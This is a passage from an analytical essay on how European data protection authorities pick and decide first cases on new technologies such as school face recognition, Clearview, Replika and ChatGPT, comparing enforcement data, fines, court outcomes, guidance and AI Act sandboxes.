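3. *A large number of people affected in several member states.* The trial affected 22 pupils in one town.
4. *A large number of complaints in several member states.* The Swedish authority acted on a television report, and nothing suggests that anybody had complained.
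5. *A fundamental issue within the EDPB's strategy.* The trial probably qualifies, since the strategy in force in 2022 dealt with new technologies.
6. *A presumed high risk under the GDPR.* The EDPB's examples are sensitive data, vulnerable people such as minors, and processing that requires an impact assessment. The trial fits all three.

The trial therefore easily meets the last criterion and arguably meets three others, although only one is required. It still fails the test because it posed no risk to anyone outside Sweden. Selected cases should also, in principle, fall under the lead-authority procedure, which does not cover public bodies such as a school board. The EDPB will not select a case without the lead authority's agreement.

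Mercadona's pilot fails for the same reason, since it took place only in Spain. Clearview had faces from every member state and complaints in several, so it meets nearly every criterion, but it had no lead authority. The words "in principle and by priority" would have allowed an exception for it. The EDPB updated the criteria in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EDPB published updated criteria for selection of cases of "strategic importance"*, and any authority can still propose a case.

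The test exists to organise joint work and does not restrict what an authority does in its own country, so none of this is a flaw. But it favours cases involving large companies with an office in the EU and users in many countries. A new capability often appears first in a pilot that has neither, so the first ruling on it will usually come from one national authority acting alone.

### What authorities say they do, and what they do

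*Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR* (Sivan-Sevilla, 2022) compared how national authorities enforce the law. The study began with 16 interviews with current and former officials and other experts, then surveyed authorities across Europe. Eighteen authorities, including Hamburg's, completed the survey. The study scored each authority on two scales of four yes-or-no questions.

One scale measured how widely an authority looks for infringements, based on whether it handles all complaints, accepts them from people who are not personally affected, opens cases on its own initiative, and extends an investigation beyond the original complaint. The other measured how harshly it responds, for instance whether it gives companies a second chance, warns them before fining, or publishes their names. Almost half the authorities scored medium or high on both scales, which the study calls a strategy of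 high deterrence.

Their actions did not match their strategies. The study had figures for 15 authorities, mostly for 2019 and 2020. Nine investigated a third or less of the complaints they received, and eleven used fines in fewer than half of the cases where they took a formal measure. Sivan-Sevilla used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small samples that looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome. Belgium, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovakia had ambitious strategies but few technical experts and too little money, and their actions fell far short of their strategies. France, Poland and the UK had enough of both and also supervised widely. Bulgaria was the exception. Its strategy was mild on paper, but it investigated 74% of complaints and chose a fine in 77% of its formal measures, and its budget was linked to the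 fines it collected.

The study also counted newspaper articles about data protection in each country and found no association between heavy coverage and harsher sanctions. Newspaper coverage could still determine which cases authorities open, which the study did not measure. The study was exploratory and relied partly on 18 authorities' descriptions of themselves, so its patterns suggest causes but do not prove them. Its most solid result is the gap between strategy and action, because that is based on counts of investigations and fines.

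Since then, all but one authority has reported a budget increase, and in 13 member states the increase exceeded 50%, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Commission Report on Six Years Application of GDPR* (2024), a law firm's summary. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) still found that most authorities struggled with large numbers of complaints and a lack of staff and money (FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*).

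The number and size of fines still differ widely between countries. According to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the authorities of 30 countries imposed 2,161 fines in 2025, worth about €1.15 billion in total. Ireland and France accounted for 88 of the fines and almost nine tenths of the money. Slovakia imposed 542 fines that averaged less than €900. Sweden, which had opened the debate about face recognition in schools, imposed three, worth €23,350 in total. A single case against a newcomer can therefore make up a large share of a country's fines for the year. The €5 million fine on Replika's maker equals a third of Italy's total, and Aena's fine is more than a fifth of Spain's.

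### Two accounts of why the first cases are small

One explanation for the small first cases is that authorities choose them on purpose, because the facts are clear and the authority is likely to win. The other is that authorities take what newspapers and complainants bring them, and these happen to bring small cases. The main European cases allow a rough comparison:

| Case | How it opened | Respondent | From opening to court ruling | Outcome |
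|---|---|---|---|---|
| School attendance, Skellefteå | Television report | Municipal school board | 2 years 4 months (appeal court) | Fine upheld |
| Clearview searches, Sweden | Press reports | Police | 1 year 7 months (first court) | Fine upheld |
| Face recognition at Mercadona | Press reports | Supermarket chain | None | Chain paid a reduced fine |
| Clearview, Hamburg | One man's complaint | US startup | None | No binding order |
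| Clearview in Italy, Greece and France | Complaints | US startup | None | €20 million fine in each, apparently unpaid |
| Clearview, UK | Joint investigation with Australia | US startup | No final ruling 4½ years after the fine | Jurisdiction in dispute |
| Replika, Italy | Press reports | Small US company | Pending | €5 million fine |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Publicised software error | OpenAI | 3 years (first court) | Fine annulled |
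| Airport boarding, Spain | Complaints | State-controlled operator | Pending | €10 million fine |

Five of the nine cases followed news reports or a publicised incident, and three followed complaints. None began with a breach notice from the controller, although authorities receive hundreds of these notices every day. This supports the second account.

The court results do not suggest that authorities picked easy wins either. Courts upheld both Swedish decisions but annulled the Italian fine on OpenAI and the Polish decision on canteen fingerprints, and the ICO lost at first instance against Clearview. OpenAI and the Swedish police were not weak opponents.

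The first account is still partly right. Plans like the Swedish authority's and the FTC staff's reluctance to bring close cases both filter the cases that arrive. Measuring how strictly they do so would require the number of similar tips each authority dropped, which authorities do not normally publish.

A third explanation, jurisdiction, fits the table better than either of these. Cross-border cases against companies with an EU headquarters go to a lead authority, often the Irish one. Other authorities can decide alone about public bodies in their own country, domestic companies, and foreign companies with no EU office. Every respondent in the table belonged to one of these groups when its case opened. Clearview, Luka and OpenAI differ greatly in size, but in early 2023 none had a recognised office in the EU. The EDPB's task force on generative AI also deals mainly with investigations of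 such companies.

If this is right, the pattern reflects the limits the law places on officials' choices more than their preferences. The explanation also implies that a large company that already has an EU headquarters will seldom face the first European ruling on a new capability, even if it introduced the capability first.

### What a small case does to the rule

A rule drawn from one case keeps some of that case's peculiarities. The Swedish view of consent depended on a school's authority over its pupils, so it gives little guidance on a gym or a concert hall, where customers are adults who can go elsewhere. At the other extreme, Clearview collected billions of faces from across the internet, and authorities could condemn that without saying how small or carefully targeted a database would have to be to be lawful.

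Readers can interpret such decisions too broadly or too narrowly. A cautious lawyer may treat the school ruling as a ban on all voluntary face recognition, while a vendor may treat it as applying only to schools. Veridas read the Mercadona decision narrowly, to its own advantage. A second or third case with different facts would make both errors less likely, but a new technology may go years without one.

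The respondent's conduct also shapes the rule, because an authority's reasoning goes untested if nobody contests it. Mercadona paid early, Clearview ignored the EU authorities, and Luka did not answer the formal charges against it. The savings bank case suggests that a complainant can bring an authority's reasoning before a judge when the controller will not. The bank had no reason to go to court, since the commissioner had taken no action against it. The customer did go to court, and his dispute over one employee looking at his data led to a ruling for the whole Union four years after he complained. However, complainants can do this mainly when the authority has refused them something, so this route seldom tests decisions that went against the controller.

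Small fines may also fail to deter. Skellefteå's school board was fined SEK 200,000. If an hour of a teacher's time costs SEK 300, the board would have recovered the fine after saving about 670 hours, or 4% of the savings it forecast for the first year. The forecast was surely too optimistic, but even a tenth of those savings would have covered the fine within five months. A school that looked only at the money might have considered the risk worth taking, especially since an authority may never find out. The warning against further use mattered much more to the board than the fine, because it removed the savings.

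Other organisations face only the risk of a fine, which depends on the likely amount and the chance of an investigation. Sivan-Sevilla's figures suggest that an investigation was unlikely in most countries in 2019 and 2020. Three fines in a year, as in Sweden in 2025, would not worry many controllers either.

### Speed, clarity and the cost of a mistake

One reason to start with small cases is that they can finish sooner. The school case went from the first letter to an appeal judgment in under two and a half years, and disputes over large platforms take much longer. Meta's challenge to a 2022 decision about children's data on Instagram was still pending when the EDPB compiled its annual report for 2025. WhatsApp challenged a 2021 EDPB decision, and the Court of Justice did not rule on the appeal over whether the company could bring that challenge until February 2026. By the time a court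 settles such a case, a new technology may have changed greatly.

A small case is also easier to understand. The Swedish decision concerned one class, one purpose and one camera, so any head teacher could see what the school had done and why the authority objected. A decision about a platform that uses data in dozens of ways, each with its own legal basis, may bind more people, but fewer of them may learn anything from it. This clarity depends on the authority explaining its decision fully, which the Swedish authority did not always do.

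Mistakes in small cases also do less harm. The Polish authority's error about canteen fingerprints affected one school, which could collect the fingerprints again, while an error about ChatGPT would have affected everyone who used it in Italy. But the harm can spread beyond the parties. If other schools had given up lawful systems because of the Polish decision, no court ruling would have compensated them, and some might never have heard of the annulment.

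The last reply is that a small case serves as a warning to other organisations. Authorities count on this, and some therefore publish the names of the organisations they investigate, as Sivan-Sevilla's interviews showed. But the study did not measure whether other organisations changed their conduct, and the evidence that they do is mostly anecdotal. Aena carried on after the Mercadona fine, whereas a Spanish port authority reviewed its system after new guidance, and Everalbum changed its app first in places with new or specific privacy laws.

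These examples suggest that general rules change third parties' behaviour more than individual sanctions do, but the sample is biased because it seldom includes organisations that drop a pilot without announcing it. A fairer test would compare how many schools or shops adopted face recognition before and after a fine, both in the country that issued it and in similar countries that had no fine. If adoption slowed only in the country with the fine, that would be good evidence of deterrence, provided no new guidance had come out at the same time.

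### Guidance, consultation and sandboxes

Authorities have other ways to settle how the law applies to a new technology, and each avoids some of the problems of a first case. Guidance can cover several kinds of system at once, as the AEPD's did for workplace biometrics, so it does not depend on one respondent's facts. It also carries over to other countries more reliably than a decision does. Most of the 18 authorities the EDPB surveyed publish its guidelines nationally without changes. But controllers have not contested guidance before publication, beyond any public consultation, and a court may read the law differently years after organisations have adapted to the guidance.

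The EU's authorities also run a joint inquiry into one subject each year. In 2025, 32 of them examined how organisations handle requests to erase data, and 764 controllers responded, from small firms to large companies and public bodies. Such an inquiry gives a much better picture of ordinary practice than a single case from the news. It suits duties that thousands of organisations already have to perform, so it would come too late for a capability that only three schools have tried.

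Prior consultation happens before any harm has occurred, and the authority normally has up to eight weeks to reply. Asking in advance helped the French region with the school gates avoid a fine. But the procedure relies on the controller to recognise the risk and act on the reply. Skellefteå's board did not recognise the risk, and Aena did not act on the reply.

The AI Act adds regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Participants that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are exempt from administrative fines for infringements during the test, but they remain liable for any damage they cause. This addresses the Swedish municipalities' objection that schools cannot learn the limits of a technology without trying it. The company also receives a report on what it did and learned, which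 can help later applicants if the authority publishes it.

The Skellefteå trial would still have been unlawful in a sandbox, though, or with a better impact assessment. A sandbox would have let the authority explain this to the board before the camera was switched on, but the board would then have had no decision to challenge in court.
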